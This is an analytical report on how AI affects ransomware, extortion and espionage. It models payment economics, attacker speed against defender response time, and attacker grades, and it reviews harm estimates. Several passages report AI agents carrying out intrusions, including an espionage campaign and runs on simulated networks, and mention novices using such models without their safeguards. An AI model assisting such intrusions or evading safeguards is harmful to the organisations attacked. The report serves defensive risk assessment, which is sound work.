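A company that pays a ransom can test a decryption key at once, but it has only the thief's promise that stolen files will be deleted. When police took down the LockBit ransomware group in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a newer case, the theft of customer data from the software company Klue in June 2026. The attackers reportedly received a ransom, and then a second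 criminal group turned out to have samples of the same data. Just 15 per cent of Coveware's clients that faced only data theft paid a ransom that quarter.

Backups help against encryption but can't undo a theft. In the Sophos survey, 66 per cent of organisations with encrypted data restored it from backups, up from 54 per cent a year earlier. Backups also reduce a crew's leverage by making the decryption key worth less. Suppose the packaging company loses $60,000 a day while its systems are down, and needs 20 days to rebuild from the backup the crew missed, or 8 days with the key. The key saves 12 days, worth $720,000, so the company should refuse to pay the $900,000 demand. If better preparation or AI help cuts the rebuild to 11 days, the key is worth only $180,000. But if AI had helped the crew find that last backup, and rebuilding from nothing took 40 days, the key would be worth $1.92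 million and the company would lose less by paying.

AI can help attackers less in the bargaining itself. Organisations that told Sophos both the ransom demanded and the amount they paid had paid a median of 90 per cent of the demand. A negotiator who always got the full amount would therefore raise the typical payment by only about 11 per cent. Persuading more victims to pay would bring in far more, since four in five of Coveware's clients pay nothing.

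Stolen files may be attackers' best means of persuading victims to pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that Chainalysis thinks ransomware crews may be getting larger payments by analysing what they stole and making more specific threats. Chainalysis doesn't attribute this to AI, though language models are good at searching thousands of files for embarrassing ones. None of the payment figures separates crews that use AI from crews that don't, so they can't show whether AI increases payments.

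Some uses of AI have weakened attackers' position. CSIS notes that two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws that come from AI-generated templates. Chainalysis says many newer, smaller crews use such poor software that victims can recover their files with a free tool.

### Cashing out and organisation

Some cybercrime researchers think technical skill was never the main limit on crime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and two other universities, point out that most offenders already use ready-made tools. The dull work of administration, dealing with customers and cashing out often stops a criminal business from growing, and police and infrastructure companies try to make that work harder. If they are right, AI that writes better malware improves a part of the business that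 was already easy.

Hughes and colleagues looked for AI's effects in 97,895 discussion threads from cybercrime forums, posted from November 2022 to December 2025, and later added threads up to July 2026. They read several thousand of the threads themselves. Skilled users saved time on ordinary coding, but beginners got little from AI and did better with existing scripts. The researchers found almost no discussion of using AI agents to cash out or run criminal services. In 2026, many more forum users took up AI coding tools, and users often complained that they couldn't make money from projects they had finished with AI.

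An older finding supports them. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) cites a study by Levchenko and colleagues, which found that a handful of banks handled payments for most purchases of goods advertised by spam. Spammers could not replace a bank as easily as they could replace a website.

Ransomware crews collect cryptocurrency, so they don't need such a bank. They do need launderers, and American and European authorities have sanctioned or indicted several. But Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Known ransomware payments that year came to about $820 million, or 1 per cent of that. A particular crew may struggle to find a launderer it trusts, but total laundering capacity is unlikely to be what limits ransomware, and victims' refusal to pay is a much more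 likely constraint.

The forum evidence is also weakest for the most profitable crime. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and they acknowledge that closed groups may behave differently. They argue that if AI were transforming cybercrime, someone would be selling the tools or guides on the forums. That argument is convincing for small-time fraud but less so for a profitable group, which has good reason to keep its methods secret. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) describes leaked chats from The Gentlemen, one of the three largest ransomware operations. About nine core members ran it with AI-assisted tools and a wider network of affiliates. The leak doesn't show how many people the group would have needed without AI.

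Organisation is also partly office work, which AI can do. CSIS describes North Korean workers who use AI to get remote jobs at Western companies under false identities and then to hold three or four jobs at once. They earn wages, so they don't have to persuade a victim to pay a ransom. An analyst should therefore split "cashing out" into the administration, which AI may make much easier, and the decisions of victims, employers and launderers, which it influences less.

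### Cheaper attacks at a lower payment rate

Falling payment rates don't make extortion unprofitable if attacks become cheaper at the same pace. Let *c* be the cost of taking one intrusion as far as a ransom demand, and *R* the amount the crew keeps when a victim pays. The crew breaks even when the share of victims who pay equals

*c* / *R*

Suppose an intrusion costs a crew $40,000 and each ransom payment brings in $400,000. The crew breaks even if one victim in ten pays. If AI cuts the cost to $4,000, it breaks even if one in a hundred pays. If 5 per cent of victims pay, the average intrusion brings in $20,000, so the crew would lose $20,000 per intrusion at the old cost and make $16,000 at the new one.

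This works only if the whole cost falls. If $30,000 of the $40,000 goes on negotiation and administration that AI doesn't make cheaper, cutting the other $10,000 to $1,000 reduces the total only to $31,000, and the crew still needs 7.75 per cent of victims to pay in order to break even. Cheaper access alone makes little difference. The Record reports that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, which would lower this crew's break-even rate from 10 to about 9.8 per cent.

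The ransomware group CL0P has tested the reply in practice, without AI being the reason. It repeatedly used a single unknown flaw in widely used business software to steal data from many organisations at once. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many paid:

| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payments |
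|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | About 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

The payment rate in CL0P's MOVEit campaign was a tenth of the rate in its earlier Accellion campaign, but the number of payments probably rose because CL0P reached at least twenty times as many organisations. Coveware estimates that nobody paid in the later Cleo campaign, and reducing the cost of an attack can't make it profitable if nobody pays. Coveware bases its estimates on its own cases, so some Cleo victims may have paid without its knowledge. The data stolen through Cleo was also not very sensitive, which may have made victims less willing to pay. But in 2025 CL0P stole much more sensitive data through Oracle's business software,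 and few victims even replied.

The market as a whole lies somewhere between MOVEit and Cleo. Claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent in 2025 while total payments fell by 8 per cent, so income per claimed attack dropped by almost two-fifths. Even so, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims for the third quarter of 2026. Falling costs would explain why attackers continued despite lower income per attack, but so would the break-up of large groups into many small ones after police action, which Chainalysis also describes.

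A low payment rate helps defenders only if the number of attacks doesn't rise to match. If the share of victims who pay falls by 90% but criminals attack ten times as many companies, they collect the same number of ransoms, and ten times as many companies have to recover. Recovery cost the organisations in the Sophos survey an average of $1.7 million, excluding any ransom.

### Espionage and the stolen archive

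A spy can benefit from stolen files without the victim agreeing to anything. After the theft, the spy still has to sort, translate and understand the files, but can do all of this on their own computers, where the victim can't see it. AI may add most to espionage at this stage, because an agency can steal far more than its staff can read.

Suppose an agency steals two million documents in a foreign language, of which 500 matter. Its twenty analysts can read 8,000 a day between them. An AI system picks out 10,000 documents, including 450 of the important ones, and the analysts read those in a day and a quarter. If a keyword search would have produced 40,000 documents, including 250 important ones, the analysts would have needed five days. Compared with that search, AI makes the work four times as fast and finds 1.8 times as many important documents. Comparing it with reading all two million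 documents, which would take 250 days, would give a two-hundredfold gain in speed, but that overstates AI's effect because no agency would have read everything.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get because agencies don't publish what they learn from stolen files. The public cases mostly concern the theft itself. CSIS describes a campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent did most of the work from reconnaissance to copying out data. It also describes LAMEHUG, a Russian group's malware that used a language model to help collect information inside the victim's network. CrowdStrike judged that the model did not make LAMEHUG meaningfully more effective. Neither case shows whether AI helped the spies understand more of what they took.

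AI triage shortens the wait between stealing data and benefiting from it much more when the data reaches someone who can use it right away. A negotiator may benefit the next morning from knowing the other side's lowest price, while a manufacturer with a rival's designs still needs engineers and a factory.

The victim can sort the same files. After the MOVEit thefts, many organisations worked out for themselves what the attackers had taken, so they relied less on the attackers' account. AI could speed this up, helping a company warn the right customers and change any passwords in the files, but it can't undo what a spy has already learned from them.

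### Disruption and lasting damage

Disrupting an organisation's operations for a while requires little special knowledge. The Record mentions a ransomware attack on a large supplier to Whole Foods that left some shops with empty shelves for days, and another on Jaguar Land Rover that caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage. AI that helps attackers take over ordinary office networks also makes such disruption easier.

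Lasting physical damage is harder to cause. The attacker has to understand what the equipment does, which safeguards would stop a dangerous change and how the operators would respond. Some of this is general engineering knowledge, which a language model can supply. The rest is specific to the site, and old drawings may not match a plant that engineers have modified for twenty years. If AI raises an attacker's chance of having the right engineering knowledge from 30 to 90 per cent, but the chance of having accurate site information stays at 10 per cent, the chance of having both rises only from 3 to 9 per cent. AI could also improve the attacker's site information if the attacker had already stolen the site's documents and needed help understanding them.

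Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network, is evidence that a model can move through such a network. It doesn't show how long a real plant would be out of action, which depends on spare parts, manual controls and the people on shift. Estimates of damage should therefore have wide ranges. When Murray and colleagues asked experts about AI's effect on ransomware, the answers varied much more for quantities such as damage per attack than for the chances of success.

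Defenders can limit the damage by recovering faster. Organisations in the Sophos survey took an average of three weeks to recover from ransomware, down from five in the 2024 edition, though Sophos doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from AI. An AI system could help staff identify which machines the attackers changed and rebuild them in the right order. But restoring the computers a week earlier won't restart a plant any sooner if it is waiting four months for a replacement turbine.

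## Adding time: breakout time and the race with the defender

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same success rate on Zero Energy, but the older model's median run took more than a day longer. Comparing only success rates would miss this difference. Defenders monitoring a network could use the extra day to notice the intruder and respond.

Analysts often combine stages with a conjunctive chain model, in which an attack succeeds only if every required stage succeeds, so they multiply the stages' chances of success. This calculation leaves out time. If each step works as often as before, the result stays the same even when AI lets the ransomware crew spread through a network in an hour instead of four days. But the crew is more likely to succeed, because it may finish before anyone at the company reacts.

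### How fast intruders spread

Breakout time is the time from initial access to the first lateral movement. Until that move, the defender has one machine to clean. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' average breakout time in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. The company calls this a 65 per cent increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year, rather than the 83 minutes implied by a 65 per cent cut in time.

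TechTarget gives CrowdStrike's average breakout times for all attackers in 2017 and 2018, and CrowdStrike (2019) breaks down the 2018 figure by type of attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* gives the averages for 2019 and 2020.

| Year | Attackers | Average breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | All | 1 hour 58 minutes |
| 2018 | All | 4 hours 37 minutes |
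| 2018 | Criminals | 9 hours 42 minutes |
| 2018 | Russian state groups | 19 minutes |
| 2019 | General average | About 9 hours |
| 2020 | General average | 4 hours 28 minutes |
| 2024 | Criminals | About 48 minutes |
| 2025 | Criminals | 29 minutes |

Russian state groups were faster in 2018, without modern AI, than the average criminal was in 2025. In 2019 CrowdStrike recommended a "1-10-60" rule, which gave companies one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to deal with it. A company that met the rule would have stopped the average criminal of 2018 with almost nine hours to spare, but in 2025 it would have been half an hour too late to prevent the first move.

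The averages can change even if no attacker gets faster or slower. Suppose half of all intrusions come from groups that take 19 minutes and half from criminals who take 9 hours 42 minutes. The average is about five hours. If the fast groups' share falls to a quarter, the average rises to over seven. SC Media reports that CrowdStrike's possible reasons for the rise after 2017 included an increase in slow attackers and better security software.

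Better defence can also lower the average breakout time, because the average excludes intruders whom defenders remove before they get beyond the first machine. Suppose half of all intruders need 20 minutes to break out and half need four hours, for an average of 2 hours 10 minutes. If defenders learn to remove every intruder within an hour, only the fast half breaks out, and the average falls to 20 minutes.

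Much of the fall in average breakout time came too early for AI to have caused it. The average halved between 2019 and 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. If the later figures are comparable, by 2024 it was about one-eleventh of its 2019 level. Even in 2025, Singer and colleagues found that existing AI set-ups rarely captured anything valuable in simulated networks. Criminals could have used AI for smaller jobs, such as writing scripts, but there are simpler explanations for the fall. CrowdStrike found no malware in 82 per cent of its 2025 detections, and intruders often used valid accounts. An intruder with an administrator's password can log in to a second machine within minutes without AI.

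CrowdStrike also counted 89 per cent more attacks by groups that use AI in 2025 than in 2024, but this doesn't show that those groups broke out sooner than others. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that the company's yearly threat-hunting report used to count only hands-on-keyboard intrusions and now includes automated ones. If CrowdStrike makes the same change to its breakout times, the average will probably fall for that reason alone, which would make it harder to compare with earlier years.

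### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is how long an intruder is present before someone detects them. Kutscher reports that the median in Mandiant's investigations fell from 416 days in 2011 to 21 in 2021 and 10 in 2023, then rose to 14 in 2025. The recent rise is consistent with the fall in breakout time, because Mandiant attributes the rise largely to spies and to North Koreans working under false identities. Both groups try to stay hidden, and each had a median dwell time of 122 days.

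A shorter dwell time may mean defenders have improved or attackers finish sooner. In 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually through a ransom note. The median dwell time in those cases was five days, and it measures how long the attackers took, because they chose when to reveal themselves. When ransomware victims found the intruder themselves, the median was twelve days.

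The choice between a median and an average also matters, because a few very long cases can raise an average a lot while barely affecting a median. Between 2018 and 2019, Mandiant's median fell from 78 days to 56, while the average in CrowdStrike's *Know Your Attackers* rose from 85 days to 95. Leaving out intrusions of more than a year lowers CrowdStrike's 2019 average to about 60 days.

Five days is about 250 times as long as 29 minutes. The two figures come from different companies' cases, but that can't explain such a large gap. Reaching a second machine is a tiny part of most ransomware attacks, so cutting the average breakout time from 48 minutes to 29 hardly changes when the attack ends. Some thefts need no lateral movement. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) mentions an intrusion in which the attacker began copying out data within four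 minutes of getting in.

### The 22-second hand-off

Mandiant also measures how quickly one criminal group passes its access to another. The hand-off time runs from the first group's earliest activity in the network to the second group's. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

AI is an unlikely cause of this striking fall. Previously, the first group broke in, advertised its access on a forum and waited for a buyer. Now the first group often agrees in advance to deliver the second group's malicious software, and an ordinary program can install it seconds after the infection. Only 9 per cent of the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025 involved this division of labour, up from 4 per cent in 2022.

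The defender usually has longer than 22 seconds, because the second group's software may be in place before anyone uses it. In one 2025 case, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the hand-off, and another 45 before the second group began issuing commands. The group then stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware.

Another of Mandiant's clients suffered two such intrusions through the same first group. The first ended in ransomware. The second began while Mandiant was still helping the client recover. The security team was on high alert and removed the intruders within two hours. Response time can vary greatly within a single company.

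### "Days to minutes"

Coker reports Microsoft's October 2026 finding that AI had cut the time needed for credential discovery, lateral movement and data theft from "days to minutes". These stages take up much more of an attack than breakout does, so speeding them up should matter more than a faster breakout. Microsoft adds that the methods are not new.

Coker reports the finding without a sample size, median or starting year. Going from one day to 50 minutes would be a 29-fold speedup, and going from five days to five minutes would be a 1,440-fold one. An analyst can use Microsoft's finding for the direction of the change but needs another source for its size. Tests on simulated networks suggest that the size depends on the target. Successful AI attacks took under an hour on Singer and colleagues' networks, but at least five hours on the much better protected Zero Energy.

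Better data may be slow to arrive. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) points out that intrusion records often contain no trace of the attacker's AI, so investigators can't easily compare attackers who use it with those who don't.

### A simple race

A simple model can convert these times into an attack's chance of success. Suppose the defender takes *m* hours on average to detect and contain an intruder, and the attack takes *T* hours. Assume also that the chance of containment is the same every hour, however long the intruder has been inside.

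If *m* is 24, that chance is about one in 24 per hour. The intruder therefore survives any given hour with a probability of about 23/24, and survives 48 hours with a probability of 23/24 multiplied by itself 48 times, or 13 per cent. Using ever shorter intervals instead of hours gives the exact formula for the chance that the attacker finishes first:

*e*^(−*T*/*m*)

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Statisticians call a waiting time of this kind exponentially distributed.

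| Defender's average time (*m*) | Attack takes 48 hours | Attack takes 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Under 0.001% | 8% |
| 24 hours | 14% | 66% |
| 162 hours | 74% | 94% |

The 162-hour figure comes from a survey CrowdStrike (2019) commissioned, in which 1,900 IT managers and security staff estimated how long they took to detect, investigate and contain an incident. The survey is old, and CrowdStrike sells faster response, so the figure is only a rough estimate of how long a slow defender takes.

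An attacker who cuts the work from 48 hours to 10 becomes almost five times as likely to succeed against the 24-hour defender, even if no step works more often than before. The same speed-up adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of success against the slow defender, who would probably have lost anyway, and 8 points against the fast one. Speed helps attackers most against companies that used to catch intruders just in time.

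The chance depends only on the ratio of *T* to *m*. If the attacker gets 4.8 times as fast, the defender can bring the chance back to 14 per cent by also getting 4.8 times as fast, cutting 24 hours to five. Microsoft (2026) expects both sides to operate increasingly at "machine speed". If they accelerate equally, the chance doesn't change.

Against a 24-hour defender, the formula gives GPT-6 Astra, with a median time of 42.6 hours, a 17 per cent chance of finishing first. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours, has a 53 per cent chance. These estimates assume that both models could keep up their pace while avoiding detection.

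### A stage that never fails

Suppose one stage of the 48-hour attack, searching the servers for valuable files, takes 20 hours and always succeeds. A stage's headroom is the most that improving its success rate can multiply the attack's overall success, and it equals 1 divided by the stage's success probability. The headroom here is 1, so an analyst who looks only at success rates would conclude that AI can't help the attacker at this stage.

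If AI cuts the search to one hour, the whole attack takes 29 hours. Against a 24-hour defender, the attack's chance of success rises from 14 to 30 per cent.

Saving *h* hours at any stage inside the victim's network multiplies the attacker's chance of finishing first by *e*^(*h*/*m*). Saving 19 hours multiplies it by 2.2, while eliminating a two-hour stage raises it by only 9 per cent. Hours saved on reconnaissance or preparation outside the network don't count, because the defender can't catch the attacker during that time.

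The multiplier can mislead if reported alone. Against a defender with an *m* of 4, the same 19 hours make success more than 100 times as likely, but the chance is still below 0.1 per cent.

### Time as a second column

These results support an objection to estimating AI's effect stage by stage. Sophos argues that attackers still have to get in, spread and copy data out, and that AI has mainly changed how fast they do it. If so, the success rates at each stage could stay almost the same while attackers win far more often.

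One reply is to give each stage a duration as well as a success rate. In the race model this works neatly, because the chance of surviving two stages in a row is the chance of surviving the first multiplied by the chance of surviving the second. Here is a 48-hour attack against a 24-hour defender:

| Stage | Success if nobody intervenes | Hours | Chance of avoiding containment | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
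| Gain more rights | 80% | 8 | 72% | 57% |
| Spread to the servers | 75% | 20 | 43% | 33% |
| Search for valuable files | 100% | 20 | 43% | 43% |

Multiplying the last column gives an overall chance of 8 per cent. If AI makes privilege escalation succeed every time, the overall chance rises to 10 per cent. If AI instead cuts the search to one hour, the chance rises to 18 per cent. Once the table includes time, the search has a headroom of 2.3 instead of 1, so the analyst no longer overlooks it. The hourly chance of containment can also differ between stages, since some kinds of activity are easier to notice.

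Whether to add the time column depends on where the success rates came from. Rates from a cyber range with no defenders leave out containment, so the column adds it. Rates from real intrusions already count attackers who ran out of time as failures, so the column would count those failures twice. Adding a separate stage for evasion creates a similar problem.

The second column works less well when stages overlap, because the value of AI at one stage then depends on how long the other takes. The crew at the packaging company spent four days spreading and two copying out files. If it had started copying as soon as it reached the first server, the two stages might have taken four days together instead of six. Halving the spreading time would then cut the total to two days, but spreading any faster would save nothing, because the copying alone takes two days.

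Stages can also merge. In a 22-second hand-off, one automated infection gets the attacker in, secures the access and opens a channel for the second group, so giving each of those steps its own duration would add no information.

A delayed response can also lead an analyst to blame the wrong stage for a failed attack. An alarm during privilege escalation may lead someone to disconnect the intruder six hours later, during the search for files, and the analyst may then record a failure of the search. Where overlaps and delays are common, it is better to simulate the whole attack on one timeline. The simulation still uses the estimates for each stage as inputs, but the chance of success is calculated for the whole sequence.

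### Noise and office hours

Working faster may also make an attacker easier to notice. In the example with a 24-hour defender, cutting the attack from 48 hours to 10 helps only if *m* stays above five hours. If the extra noise lowers *m* to four hours, the fast attack succeeds 8 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the slow one.

How far noise lowers *m* depends on how much of the defender's time goes to detection. Suppose detection takes four of the 24 hours and response takes the other 20. Even if the attacker is so noisy that the defender detects the intrusion at once, *m* falls only to 20, and a ten-hour attack still succeeds 61 per cent of the time. CrowdStrike (2026) describes a campaign to exploit victims' AI services that made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The campaign should have been easy to recognise, because no human user could make requests that fast,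 but it still caused large losses.

AI agents trigger 2.5 times as many detection leads as people do, according to a separate summary from CrowdStrike (2026). This is only weak evidence that attackers' agents are noisy, because companies run many agents of their own, and their harmless activity can set off alerts too.

Assuming a constant hourly chance is unrealistic for many companies. Nobody watches the packaging company's network at night, so an attack that starts at eight in the evening and takes ten hours is over before the first employee arrives. Its chance of finishing first is close to 100 per cent, whatever the company's average response time. A 48-hour attack during the week has to continue through at least one full working day. For this company, AI would matter most if it cut an attack from slightly longer than a night to slightly shorter.

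Fixed procedures have a similar effect. Sophos describes an AI-assisted investigation that recommends within minutes how to contain an intruder, while the customer's rules require a change ticket, a maintenance window and up to 48 hours. If the company waits that long, any attack that takes less than 48 hours succeeds, even if the alarm goes off in the first minute. Detecting such attacks faster doesn't help until the company changes its rules, for example by approving some automated responses in advance.

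A single exponential curve also fits Mandiant's dwell times poorly. With a median of 14 days, the curve predicts that about one intrusion in 8,000 will have a dwell time over six months, but the actual share in 2025 was 11.6 per cent, or about one in nine. The curve predicts too few very short stays as well. It puts 29 per cent of intrusions within a week, but the actual share was 41.5 per cent. The most likely reason is that the data include both alert and inattentive companies, and both quick criminals and patient spies.

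An analyst who uses one average for such a mixture can overestimate the benefit of speed. Suppose half of an attacker's targets have an *m* of 4 hours and half have an *m* of 44, which averages 24. Cutting the attack from 48 hours to 10 raises its overall chance of success from 17 to 44 per cent, but using the average *m* would give a rise from 14 to 66 per cent. Calculating each group's chance separately and then averaging the results is safer.

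### Attackers who are not racing

A spy's attack may never be finished. The longer the access lasts, the more the spy can read, and hurrying only adds to the risk of discovery. Kutscher mentions that spies using BRICKSTORM, malware for network devices that few security tools can monitor, have had dwell times of nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find the intruder they may have no record of how the intrusion began.

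The race formula doesn't suit such a spy, but *m* is still useful because it is the average time before the defender ends the access. If AI halves the chance of detection and containment in any given hour, the spy's average time inside doubles. For a criminal who needs ten hours against a defender who takes 24 hours on average, the same improvement in stealth would raise the chance of success only from 66 to 81 per cent. A fast but noisy AI system could therefore help the criminal without helping the spy.

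## Repeating the estimate for criminals and for states

Suppose an AI agent can gain rights and spread through an ordinary company's network in 30 per cent of its attempts. A beginner who succeeds 1 per cent of the time without the agent would become thirty times as successful with it. A ransomware crew that succeeds 60 per cent of the time by hand would succeed half as often with the agent, and would use it only to save time. A state intelligence service that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and wants one particular target would probably not use the agent, because a failed attempt could close its only way in.

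The agent is equally good in all three cases, but the baselines differ. An analyst therefore needs a separate table of stages for each kind of attacker.

### Five grades of operation

Analysts often grade attackers by operational capacity, on a scale of resources from OC1 to OC5. The US research organisation RAND introduced the scale in a 2024 study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft. Murray and colleagues use it for their nine scenarios and describe the lower grades in terms of people and money.

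| Grade | Typical operation | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | A small-time criminal's attack | One to three people, about $10,000 |
| OC3 | A criminal syndicate's attack | About ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | An operation by a leading state service | Between those of OC3 and OC5 |
| OC5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

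The grades apply to operations, so a state service that sends routine phishing messages isn't running an OC5 operation. Each grade includes everything the lower ones can do, and RAND treats the boundaries as points on a continuum. OC3 is especially mixed, since it includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. A disgruntled employee already has access, so AI that writes phishing messages helps them much less than it helps an outside crew at the same grade.

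RAND also asked experts to rate how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing a model was for each grade of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The full list includes bribery, planting an employee and armed break-ins, so a criminal group whose AI could hack as well as a state's best hackers would still lack many of the state's capabilities.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the top two grades. Many with a national security background told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates for states are therefore based on less evidence than estimates for criminals.

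### What each attacker lacked before AI

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, gives an official comparison by stage and looks two years ahead. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift, and significant uplift.

| Stage | Most capable states | Other capable states and organised criminals | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
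| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying out data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Novices have both the highest rating in the table, for deception, and the lowest, for lateral movement. The NCSC expected lateral movement to keep depending on human expertise, so AI would help only attackers who already had some. That was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra reached its goal on the Zero Energy range in every run without human help, and a novice's baseline for that work is close to zero. AI may now be able to help novices most with lateral movement, provided they can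 get such a model without its safeguards.

A low-skill criminal used to lack the time to research victims, the ability to write fluently in their language, and nearly all the skill needed after entry. AI supplies the first two cheaply, but its help with tools is less dependable. CSIS notes that a service called Xanthorox AI offers malicious code with instructions for as little as $300, but such code often contains serious errors that beginners often can't recognise. The cost of running a better model is a small obstacle, since the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168 and an OC1 budget of $1,000 would pay for five such runs. Getting past the model's safeguards is harder. Even with full control of a network, a beginner still has to persuade the victim to pay and then convert the ransom into money they can spend.

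An organised ransomware group, like the crew that attacked the packaging company, has people who can carry out every stage, but too few of them. AI mostly gives such a group more labour, and its members know enough to notice the AI's mistakes. Once labour is plentiful, the group's income depends more on whether victims pay, and most refuse. More attacks also attract more police attention, which Murray and colleagues' estimators gave as one reason attempts per attacker were not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios.

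A state service already has skilled people and a store of exploits. RAND gives the example of an exploit that costs $500,000 to buy or develop, and notes that states use such investments many times. Cheaper exploits therefore save a state less on each operation, as with reused malware.

State services are more likely to run short of analysts to read what they steal, and they can never be sure of staying hidden. AI helps with the reading. It helps less with secrecy, because a patient spy gains little from speed and risks a lot by creating extra activity that defenders might notice. However, AI may make the spy harder to identify after discovery. CSIS points out that investigators recognise groups partly by their language and coding habits, which disappear when AI writes the messages and the code.

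These differences in what attackers want will probably last. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

### Nine scenarios compared

Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments (OC1) to a state that steals missile and aircraft designs (OC5). Holding defences constant, they estimated the yearly damage from each scenario with no useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a future AI that could solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks.

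With the AI of October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, state espionage and OC3 ransomware against large companies. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, where AI could gather information about recipients and write them personal messages. Beyond that, Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and the uplift.

It would be odd if AI made spies less effective, because they could stop using it. Murray and colleagues trace the fall partly to their simulated experts. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on OC3 ransomware against small companies, but for the other eight scenarios a language model played five invented experts. These simulated experts wrote that current AI tools would hinder a state's operation and might mislead its staff, so they lowered several factors slightly. The model multiplies its factors,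 so small reductions compound. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage each fall by 10 per cent, the total falls by 34 per cent.

The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which can lower an average even when the most likely value rises. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean depends on the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

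(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage from an operation is most likely $10 million but could range from $4 million to $100 million. The mean is $24 million. A simulated expert then raises the most likely figure to $11 million to account for AI, but gives a range of only $6 million to $16 million. The mean drops to $11 million, although the expert estimated that AI would make the typical operation more damaging.

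The estimated fall for espionage is therefore very weak evidence that AI hinders spies. Using simulated experts also makes it harder to compare criminals with one another. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Human experts might have ranked the other eight scenarios differently.

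The choice of scenarios also limits the comparison. Murray and colleagues left out attacks they considered unrealistic, such as an amateur attacking critical infrastructure. That makes sense for a baseline, but it means the nine scenarios exclude what would be the clearest case of capability uplift, an amateur becoming able to carry out such an attack.

They tested whether AI lets attackers move up to larger victims by comparing a small target with a large one. For ransomware, the number of groups attacking small companies rose with AI, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. For critical infrastructure, more attackers turned to large facilities in the models, especially with the future AI, but successful attacks grew less on large facilities than on small ones.

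### Where $67.9 billion of harm falls

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative dollar estimates of how yearly harm would differ between attackers if a model as capable as Mythos Preview were open to the public. It groups attackers into five tiers, AT1 to AT5, adapted from RAND's grades.

| Tier | Typical attacks | Yearly harm without AI | Added by AI | Increase |
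|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 22% |
| AT2 | Email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion | 17% |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion | 12% |
| AT4 | Zero-day attacks, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.4% |
| AT5 | Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole nation | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.03% |

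For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the extra attempts by their chance of success and by the harm each success does. Phishing, for example, starts at 80 million attempts a year. AI adds a fifth, or 16 million, of which 12 per cent succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $19.2 billion. Overall, they estimate that AI adds $67.9 billion in harm, of which $49.65 billion comes from the two lowest tiers and only $0.25 billion from the two highest.

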